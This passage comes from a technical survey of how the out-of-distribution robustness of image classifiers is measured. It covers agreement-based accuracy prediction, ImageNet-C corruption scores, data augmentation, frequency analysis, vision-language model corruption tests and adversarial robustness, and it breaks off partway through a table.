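For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with 80% ID accuracy has a probit of 0.842, so the line gives an OOD probit of 0.544, or 70.7% accuracy. The line for actual accuracies gives 68.7%, so the estimate is two points too high, close to the method's average error of 2.1 points on that dataset. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each network's agreements with the others. Its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points on the eight datasets with a strong correlation, and about 5 points on Camelyon17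 and iWildCam.

ALine-S applies the same equation to every network, so as long as the slope is positive, it ranks networks exactly as ID accuracy does. It also estimates how far accuracy will fall and gives a warning when the agreement points do not form a line. The method depends on the accuracy and agreement lines matching, which nobody has fully explained. The lines do not match for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests and nearest neighbours, even when those classifiers' accuracies lie on a line.

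Spurious features make predictions based on agreement overestimate accuracy. Twenty copies of B, for example, would all rely only on the background, so any two would agree on every photograph, both in the training collections and in the swapped future. Agreement would stay the same while accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. Liang and colleagues observed a milder form of this on their datasets with spurious features, where agreement was consistently higher than accuracy and predictions based on it would have been too optimistic.

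*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of such predictors. It covers ten methods, all of which use unlabelled target data, across 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. For each dataset, the researchers computed Spearman's rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called a method effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows the agreement method and average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC estimates accuracy as the share of target inputs on which a model's confidence exceeds a threshold learned from ID data.

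| Dataset | Shift | Agreement | ATC | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions | 0.991 | 0.951 | 9 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 0.932 | 0.970 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | New collection | 0.996 | 0.993 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual views | 0.973 | 0.794 | 5 |
| iWildCam | New camera sites | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | −0.637 | 0.296 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Birds on the unusual background | 0.473 | 0.219 | 1 |
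| CelebA | Blond men | 0.162 | 0.392 | 0 |
| CheXpert | A rare group of patients | −0.530 | 0.052 | 1 |

Most methods worked on the CIFAR corruptions, the kind of data their inventors had most often used to test them. They failed on the last three datasets, where the test set is the group for which a spurious feature points to the wrong label. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training photographs are women, and networks label blond men as not blond with high confidence. Backgrounds also change in NICO++, but Yu and colleagues suggest that these changes mainly alter the inputs and leave the relation between input and label alone. They also ran five of the methods on single object categories from another dataset, which are subgroups without a strong spurious feature, and found average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

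The exact values for the rare groups are uncertain. Yu and colleagues had 30 models for each of those datasets, and the CelebA test set has only 180 images, so a model's measured accuracy can easily be off by three or four points. The failures are too consistent for this uncertainty to explain them fully. A larger problem is that the comparison leaves out plain ID accuracy, so readers can't tell from the table how much any of the ten methods improves on it for ranking models.

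*STAMP* (2026) does report such a comparison, for a score that needs no target data. The score compares the distance between a model's outputs on pairs of inputs classed as stable with the distance on random pairs. After adjustment for ID accuracy, its correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.66 on ImageNet-C, 0.70 on ImageNet-R and 0.94 on ObjectNet. These are the developers' own figures. If they hold for other collections of models, ID accuracy misses a good deal that an engineer could measure without any target images.

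## Corruption robustness: accuracy on degraded images

ID test images are usually as clean as the training images, but photographs taken in use may be dark, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. To measure corruption robustness, researchers use software to degrade labelled test images, then count how many the classifier still gets right. The original labels remain correct, so researchers don't have to collect new photographs.

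### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images:

- **noise**: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise;
- **blur**: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- **weather**: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
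- **digital**: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type comes in five severities, for 75 corruptions in all. Many include random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. CIFAR-10-C applies the same approach to the small CIFAR-10 images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is, and they ask anyone who does so to report it. Researchers may use any other training images, the usual cropping and mirroring, and distortions outside the list, such as uniform noise. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one per category. It is hard to keep the test corruptions out of training for recent networks, which learn from huge collections of web images, many of them already blurred or compressed. LAION-C, a 2025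 benchmark, uses newly designed distortions for this reason.

### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each error rate by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(f, c) be the error rate of network f on corruption c, averaged over the five severities. The corruption error (CE) is

CE(f, c) = 100 × E(f, c) / E(AlexNet, c)

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A second version uses only the errors that the corruption adds to a network's clean error:

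relative CE(f, c) = 100 × (E(f, c) − clean error of f) / (E(AlexNet, c) − clean error of AlexNet)

JPEG compression shows why relative CE is needed. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and 60.7% of compressed ones, so compression adds 17.2 points to its error. A hypothetical newer network with a clean error of 33.5% and the same 17.2-point increase would get 50.7% of compressed images wrong. Its CE would be 50.7/60.7, or 84%, which is lower than AlexNet's 100% only because the newer network is more accurate on clean images. Its relative CE would be 100%, because compression raises both networks' error by the same amount.

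VGG-19 has a clean error of 27.6% and a CE of 94 on JPEG images, which corresponds to an error of about 57.1%. It makes slightly fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed images, but compression raises its error by 29.5 points, giving it a relative CE of 172. Over all 15 corruptions, VGG-19 has an mCE of 88.9 and a relative mCE of 122.9, while ResNet-50 scores 76.7 and 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that progress from AlexNet to ResNet had barely changed corruption robustness in itself.

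Like effective robustness, the relative score can improve when a network gets worse. A classifier that gets every clean image wrong has a relative CE of 0. The two scores are therefore best read together, alongside the clean error.

Corruption scores do add information to clean accuracy. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7) and a much lower relative mCE (92.8 against 105.0). Selecting by corruption robustness instead of ID accuracy would therefore change an engineer's choice from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

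### The argument for the proxy

Few users care about artificial frost for its own sake. The case for treating mCE as a measure of OOD robustness has four premises:

1. Images met in use are often degraded in ways that the training images were not.
2. The 15 types are a fair sample of those degradations.
3. The average over the sample estimates the average in use.
4. The network has not trained on anything like the test corruptions, so its success should extend to degradations outside the list.

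Few people would dispute the first premise, since low light produces noise, a moving camera produces motion blur, and lenses ice over. But it limits the conclusion to damage to the image, so the conclusion doesn't cover changes in what the image shows.

In the cow and camel example, suppose shape has the value +0.1 or −0.1 and background has the value +1 or −1, with the sign indicating cow or camel. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both features flips the sign of shape 15.9% of the time. The accuracy of the shape classifier S therefore falls from 85% to 0.85 × 0.841 + 0.15 × 0.159, or about 74%. Flipping the sign of background would take noise of ten standard deviations, so the background classifier B stays at 92%. B's lead over S grows from 7 points to 18, and its accuracy drops less. B therefore does better on both versions of the corruption score, even though it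 gets 10% in the swapped future.

### What augmentation improves

To improve corruption robustness, researchers mainly recommend data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images. AugMix applies random chains of simple operations, such as shifting an image or inverting its bright pixels, and blends the results. DeepAugment takes a network that normally compresses or sharpens images, randomly zeroes, negates or otherwise disturbs its weights and signals, and passes each training image through it. The output shows the same object, oddly distorted. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant direction.

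Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested whether such methods also help with natural shifts. They compared larger networks, self-attention layers (which let a network relate distant parts of an image), pre-training on more data and several augmentations. For this they collected four new datasets:

- *Real Blurry Images* has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr in 100 ImageNet classes.
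- *ImageNet-R*, which Taori and colleagues also used, has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- *StreetView StoreFronts* has shop fronts in 20 classes. The training images show North American shops in 2019, taken with a new camera system. Each OOD test set changes only the year, the camera or the country.
- *DeepFashion Remixed* has photographs of clothing. Its eight OOD test sets change the size, visibility or viewpoint of the garment, or the zoom.

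The table gives error rates in per cent, except for mCE and the clothing score. The clothing score is mean average precision over the OOD test sets, and higher is better. All networks except the larger one are ResNet-50s. A dash means no result is available.

| Method | Clean error | mCE | Real blur | ImageNet-R | Shops in France | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9 | 76.7 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
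| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 21.7 | 69.3 | 54.3 | 58.7 | – | 57.1 |
| Pre-training on ten times the data | 22.4 | 65.8 | 54.8 | 62.8 | – | 58.3 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 25.4 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 | – | – |
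| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 94.0 | 71.6 | 68.6 | – | – |

DeepAugment combined with AugMix gives the lowest mCE in the table, although its clean error is slightly higher than that of ordinary training. An engineer who looked only at clean accuracy would have rejected it. The combination also gives the lowest error on real blur and on renditions, so gains on artificially corrupted images can carry over to unaltered ones.

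The evidence is strongest for blur. For nine of the networks, the published error rates on ImageNet-C's four blurs and on Real Blurry Images have a rank correlation of about 0.95, so ImageNet-C is a good guide to which network handles real blur better. The gains are much smaller on the real photographs, however. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error on artificial blur by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but lowers the error on real blur by only 7 points.

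The benefit disappears when the shift is geographical. Error rates roughly double on French shop fronts with every augmentation, and DeepAugment, the best single method on ImageNet-C, has a higher error rate there than ordinary training. Its error rate is also higher on the familiar North American shop fronts (30.5% against 27.2%). A change of year or camera hardly affects any of the networks. On clothing, some methods raise the OOD score by two or three points, but they raise the ID score by about as much, so Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that only ID performance seems to matter on that dataset.

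Pre-training and self-attention both lower mCE considerably, but neither lowers the error on renditions by much more than a percentage point. Pre-training helps far more than augmentation on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. It raises accuracy there from 2.2% to 11.4%, while DeepAugment with AugMix reaches only 3.9%.

Hendrycks and colleagues' results are compatible with the correlation of only 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2, although Hendrycks and colleagues present them as a refutation. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary clear photographs, so resistance to blur or odd textures helps little there. The corruptions seem to be a reasonable sample of changes to texture and fine detail, but a poor sample of the other shifts in these studies.

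Critics quoted in the review *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also argue that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because the network gets no prior information about the corruption, even when it processes many images with the same one. For example, a security camera with a scratched lens sends thousands of pictures with the same scratch, and a system could adapt to it. Standard ImageNet-C scores don't measure this adaptation.

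### What the average hides

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur with roughly their real-world frequency. However, mCE weights all 15 corruption types equally, so frosted glass counts as much as low light. A harbour camera and a phone encounter corruptions at different frequencies, so they need different weights, which mCE doesn't provide.

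Dividing by a baseline's errors changes the weights again. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared four ways of training a network on CIFAR-10 and used the ordinarily trained network as the baseline for mCE. Adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack, raised average accuracy on the corrupted images from 77% to 81% but worsened mCE from 100 to 108.

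Two of the corruptions show how this can happen. Under impulse noise, adversarial training lowered the error by 14.5 points, from 45.7% to 31.2%, which reduced the CE from 100 to 68. Under changed brightness, it raised the error by only 7.9 points, from 5.1% to 13.0%, but the CE rose from 100 to 255 because the baseline made so few mistakes. Average accuracy and mCE can therefore rank two networks in opposite orders on the same predictions.

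The more serious problem is that one method can help with some corruptions and hurt with others. The table shows some of Yin and colleagues' results as percentage accuracy. Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to the training images. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of image operations, but Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from it because the test includes them.

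| Training | Average | mCE | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 100 | 68 | 54 | 57 | 90 | 82 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 83 | 98 | 92 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 57 |
| Adversarial | 81 | 108 | 83 | 69 | 80 | 73 | 77 |
| AutoAugment | 86 | 64 | 78 | 86 | 76 | 95 | 95 |

Gaussian augmentation raises average accuracy by six points but lowers accuracy by 18 points in fog and 25 under changed contrast. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% and lowered it in fog from 57% to 47%. A company running cameras on a foggy coast would therefore be better off with the network trained without Gaussian augmentation, despite its lower average.

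### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues explain this trade-off by breaking images down into regular wave patterns of different frequencies. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and make up its large areas of light and dark. High-frequency waves make up fine detail such as edges and grain. For a corruption that turns image X into C(X), they measure

share of high frequencies = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

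where H is a filter that keeps only the high-frequency part. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so it has a far larger high-frequency share than the images do, while fog and contrast changes act mostly at low frequencies.

Training with noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network relies more on large patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb. Yin and colleagues tested this by adding single wave patterns of fixed strength to the test images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The networks with Gaussian augmentation or adversarial training were much more robust than the ordinary network at high frequencies but less robust at the very lowest. When noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two.

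The frequency account works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", which had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. If only frequency mattered, the training should have protected against fog. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but cannot ignore low frequencies because they contain most of the image.

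Networks also differ in which frequencies they are sensitive to. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measured this sensitivity from the gradient of a network with respect to its input and found that it depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Frequency helps explain why training on noisy images can reduce accuracy on foggy ones, but it does not let an engineer replace the 15 corruption scores with one score for high frequencies and another for low ones.

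### When augmentations resemble the test

The rule against training on the test corruptions still allows training on augmentations that resemble them. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Augmentations that move or bend the image helped a great deal, but colour changes did not help. This is because the training procedure overlays several altered copies of an image, and a few overlaid shifted copies look much like a blur.

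To measure such resemblance, they describe any image transformation t by a vector f(t), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

minimal sample distance = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖ over many sampled augmentations a

where f̄(c) is the average vector of the corruption. They take the smallest distance because a network needs only a few similar examples. In one test, they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it.

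Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentation operations. The more an augmentation resembled a corruption, the lower the network's error on that corruption usually was. The rank correlation between error and the distance from augmentation to corruption was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but not for brightness.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar by generating 30 new corruptions and choosing the ten least like those of ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network would have about the same error rate on both sets, and they fixed the selection method before looking at how the augmentations performed. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their error rates, show how many points each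 method gains over ordinary training.

| Method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

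Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C but loses nearly all its advantage on the new set. AugMix and DeepAugment keep more than half of theirs. Five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, including a vision transformer, show no consistent loss, so the new set probably isn't just harder in general.

The premise that success extends beyond the listed corruptions is therefore partly true for broad augmentations and mostly false for narrow ones. The remaining gains are also uneven, since DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by little more than two on dark sparkles. Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary learning with very small datasets, with augmentations as the training examples and 15 corruption types as the whole test set. They recommend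 keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. They also suggest that resemblance between augmentations and corruptions may explain the conflict between Taori and colleagues and *The Many Faces of Robustness*, since the two groups used different synthetic and real corruptions.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers another explanation of why some augmentations generalise better. It reports that methods that produce many images close to the originals improve robustness overall, while a style augmentation that produces no such images gives no gain. In the earlier studies, style transfer did lower the error on ImageNet-C. The results may differ because the networks in those studies also trained on the unaltered photographs.

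### Corruption tests for vision-language models

Researchers have since applied corruption tests to vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, gave seven of them, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, multiple-choice questions on chemistry and mathematics. They degraded the pictures by blurring, lowering the contrast, cropping or rotating, each at four strengths. Their Robustness Corruption Index is the plain average of four terms, and lower is better:

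- the share of clean accuracy lost, 1 − (corrupted accuracy / clean accuracy);
- the absolute change in expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy;
- the loss of variety in the model's answers across the test;
- the average severity, on a scale set by the researchers, of the errors in answers that changed from right to wrong.

Adding calibration is reasonable, since a user may cope with a model that becomes less accurate as long as its confidence falls too. But the index uses the absolute change in ECE, so it penalizes a model whose ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05 under blur as much as one whose ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.15. For models that report no confidence, Rehman and Shafique average the other three terms and argue that this keeps the scores comparable. This is true only if the calibration term is about as large as the others.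 For example, if the other terms are all 0.20 and ECE changes by 0.04, the index is 0.16 if the model reports its confidence and 0.20 if it doesn't, although its answers are the same.

On the ScienceQA chemistry questions, GPT-4.1 and InternVL2.5-8B, a much smaller open model, both got 85.1% right with clean images. With degraded images, GPT-4.1 fell to 80.3% and InternVL to 84.0%, and their indices were 0.100 and 0.065. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 58.5% to 43.6% and had the worst index, 0.348. Among these three models, those that lost more accuracy had higher indices. LLaVA-NeXT had an average accuracy of 39.4% on both clean and degraded images, so its index of 0.182 must come entirely from terms other than accuracy.

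The results on a harder chemistry test, MMJEE, are much less reliable. The accuracies on clean images are all multiples of 1/46, which suggests the test had only 46 questions. Several models did slightly better with degraded images than with clean ones. Claude Opus 4.7 got no questions right with clean images. The accuracy term would then require dividing by zero, yet its published index is 0.298.

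Rehman and Shafique also removed growing parts of each picture from one side, and the ranking of the models changed. InternVL, which had been the most robust to blur, low contrast, rotation and central cropping, was one of the weaker models in this test. Its accuracy on ScienceQA fell to 42.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 68.7%, ten points higher than with the complete pictures.

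## Adversarial robustness: accuracy under the worst small change

A corruption test applies the same kinds of damage to every image, while an adversarial test searches for the most damaging small change to each one. Such changes are easy to find. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, write that for virtually any correctly classified image, some barely visible change alters a network's answer, whereas random noise must be very strong to do so.

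Researchers first studied these changes as a security problem. The reason to use them as a proxy for OOD performance is that a model that withstands the worst small change also withstands every accidental small change.

### Robust error, norm and budget

Let δ be a change to an image x, meaning a list of numbers added to its colour values, and let ε be the largest size of change allowed, called the budget. Then

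robust error of f = the expected value, over (x, y) from P, of the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [f(x + δ) ≠ y]

where the bracket is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. An image therefore counts as an error if any allowed change leads to a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. With a budget of zero it equals ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as the budget grows. The label stays that of the original image, so the budget has to be small enough that no person would relabel the result.

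In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) equivalently define robust accuracy as the share of images whose nearest misclassified input is more than ε away.

Distance depends on the norm ‖·‖, and three norms are common:

- **ℓ∞**: the largest change to any single colour value;
- **ℓ2**: the ordinary length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
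- **ℓ1**: the sum of the absolute changes.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows every value to change by about 0.03. If they all change by that much, the change has an ℓ2 length of 12.2, which is too large for an ℓ2 limit of 3. But the ℓ2 limit allows nine values to go all the way from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ limit doesn't. A score under one norm therefore doesn't carry over to another. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) found that every existing model did worse than random guessing when it had to withstand the worst of several kinds of attack.

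The budget ε, the most an attacker may change each feature, matters just as much. The table shows how accuracy depends on ε in the cow and camel example, with shape again at ±0.1 and background at ±1.

| Budget ε | B | S (shape) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of 0.05, the attacker cannot change the sign of either feature, so adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can reverse the sign of shape in every photograph that S got right, but reversing the sign of background takes a change of more than 1. S does not have the higher adversarial accuracy at any budget, although it is the better classifier in the swapped future.

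### Weak attacks overstate robustness

Finding the exact maximum for a neural network is computationally intractable in general, so researchers run an attack algorithm and count the images on which it succeeds. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at the image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate how the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, depends on each colour value.
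3. Move the values a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the answer is wrong.

A successful attack proves that the image has a harmful change within the budget, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value. In *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 41.8% under ten steps of PGD, 33.5% under twenty, and 0.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different objective.

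A defence can also block PGD by making the gradients in step 2 vanish, without making the network robust. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences of this kind, such as compressing the image or resizing it at random before classification. None improved accuracy under random noise. A noise test needs no gradients, so they recommend it as a check on any claimed defence.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public comparison that tests every model with the same suite of attacks, AutoAttack. The suite combines white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, with black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. In an earlier large study, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original publications reported for almost every defence. Developers can still tune a defence against a fixed suite, so *RobustBench* also accepts results from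 adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack signals that its own accuracy figure may be too high.

### The case for adversarial training

The measure recommends adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training image and the network learns from the altered version:

choose the weights that minimise the average, over training examples, of the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)

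Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, give a theoretical reason to expect that this helps under distribution shift. They measure a shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the effort of transporting one distribution onto another. In its ∞ version, the distance is the longest move that the best transport plan requires. The core of the argument is short:

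1. If a new distribution Q is within distance r of the training distribution P, every image from Q has a partner from P at most r away.
2. An attack with budget r may make that same move. As long as the label stays the same, the loss on the image from Q is at most the worst-case loss around its partner.
3. Averaged over all pairs, the risk on Q is at most the robust risk on P.

This bound covers every Q within the distance, so we don't need to know which one will occur. In the blur future, for example, shape changes sign in a quarter of the photographs, a move of 0.2. At a budget of 0.2, B's robust error is 8%, the same as its actual error in that future. For S, the bound is 100% and the actual error is 40%. In the swapped future, backgrounds move from +1 to −1, a distance of 2. Both classifiers have a robust error of 100% at that budget, so the bound is correct but gives no information.

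Yi and colleagues extend the argument to a network that has seen only n training images. With probability at least 1 − θ, the worst risk within distance r exceeds the training risk by at most

κ + M · √( ((2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/θ)) / n )

Here κ is the average amount by which an attack with budget 2r can change the loss on a training image, M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of input values, and D is the largest ℓ1 distance between two possible images. The bound does not grow with the size of the network, which Yi and colleagues count as an advantage over older bounds. But it gives no usable number for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so D can be close to 3,072. Even if r were 1, enough to turn a black image white, the exponent would be over 6,000, and 50,000 training images are too few to offset an exponent that large.

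A held-out test set largely avoids this problem. Robust accuracy on 10,000 test images has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, so the estimate is reliable if the attack is strong enough. The argument then depends on whether real shifts stay within the perturbation budget.

### How far natural shifts move an image

Most distribution shifts are probably larger than the changes adversarial training covers. Modestly brightening a 224 by 224 image, by raising every colour value by 0.1, changes it by 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 39 in the ℓ2 norm. Common training budgets for such images go up to about 8/255, or 0.03, in ℓ∞ and 5 in ℓ2. Yi and colleagues exclude ImageNet-R from their theory because most pixels differ between a photograph and a cartoon. For shifts such as a new hospital or country, even measuring the distance is hard, because two finite collections of photographs contain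 hardly any close pairs even when they come from the same source.

Adversarial training may still help with larger shifts for reasons outside the theorem, so Yi and colleagues tested it. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, ℓ∞ training raised a ResNet-34's average accuracy from 57.8% to 73.8%, and ℓ2 training raised it to 71.0%. ℓ∞ training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 34.8% to 80.2%, but lowered it from 67.0% to 41.0% in fog and from 36.8% to 16.1% under changed contrast. Average accuracy on the corrupted images first rose with the perturbation budget, then fell as larger budgets reduced clean accuracy.

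Their ImageNet-C results look even better, with average accuracy rising from 15.0% to 36.3% under ℓ2 training and gains on all 15 corruptions. But the 15.0% baseline is suspiciously low. Mintun and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 that reached 41.9%, more than Yi and colleagues' best adversarially trained network did. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, adversarial training made mCE worse. The CIFAR-10 gains are therefore better supported than the ImageNet ones.

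Yi and colleagues also applied adversarial training to BERT, a language model, by altering the vectors that represent words. When the model was trained on short expert film reviews and tested on long amateur ones, adversarial training raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 91.5%. With the two sets of reviews swapped, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 88.5%. Results on a sentence similarity test were mixed. The gains on film reviews are evidence for the training method, but the theorem doesn't explain them, because the difference between a short review and a long one is not a small change.

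Robust error can also be too strict, because it counts errors on inputs that no camera would produce. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial image task in which they could confine an attack to the data manifold, the set of images that the task can generate. Confining the attack removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and most of the rest were on images that are difficult for people too. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

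Small accidental changes may reduce accuracy more on real photographs than in this controlled task. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on images with the heaviest Gaussian noise. It got 57% right when software added the noise directly, but only 10% on the published files of the same test, which had been JPEG-compressed. People can hardly see the difference, and nobody had chosen it to fool a network. Small accidental changes can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, at least on images that are already noisy.

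If most natural shifts lie outside the budget, robust accuracy should predict little about them. Consistent with this, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 on ImageNetV2. Video is a partial exception, which also fits because neighbouring frames differ only slightly.

### Why attack scores and noise scores move together

Random noise moves an image much further than an attack does, yet training against one usually helps against the other. Ford and colleagues explain this with a classifier whose decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, is flat. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the answer, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. If the noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the boundary must therefore be at distance

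d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function from the plots of ID and OOD accuracy.

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the probit is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23. This distance is the same for any image size, but the length of the noise is about σ√n for an image with n colour values, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a 224 by 224 one. So a network that correctly classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a 224 by 224 image, at a distance of 39, still has an error only 0.23 away, about 170 times closer. An attacker can reach that error with such a small change because the whole change goes in its direction.

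Real decision boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than its noise results implied. Adversarial training and training with noise each improved robustness to both kinds of change, but each helped more with the kind used in training.

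The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related limit that holds for error regions of any shape. For copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the median distance to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate under that noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 would require an error rate of at most about 3 in 10 million, so a model needs almost perfect accuracy under noise to have good robustness to attacks on noisy images.

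The link holds for noise and similar corruptions, but not for fog or changed contrast. Ford and colleagues also found an exception on handwritten digits, where a network became more robust to small attacks without becoming more accurate on noisy images.

### Average-case robustness

Since the worst change may never occur, some researchers measure how often random changes of limited size cause errors. Zhang and colleagues compare training methods on this basis, using 229 models and seven datasets. They define the probabilistic robustness of an input as

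PR(x, γ) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y, when δ is a random change within a budget γ

and average it over the test images that the model classifies correctly without any change. Excluding the others is deliberate, on the grounds that a model that sticks to a wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense.

The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The random changes are uniform, up to 0.08 per colour value. The last column, calculated from their figures, is PR times clean accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the network gets right both with and without noise. CVaR training concentrates on the random changes with the highest loss, and AT-PR uses attacks to look for regions where all changes cause errors.

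| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Carlini–Wagner | PR | Right on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 72.3 |
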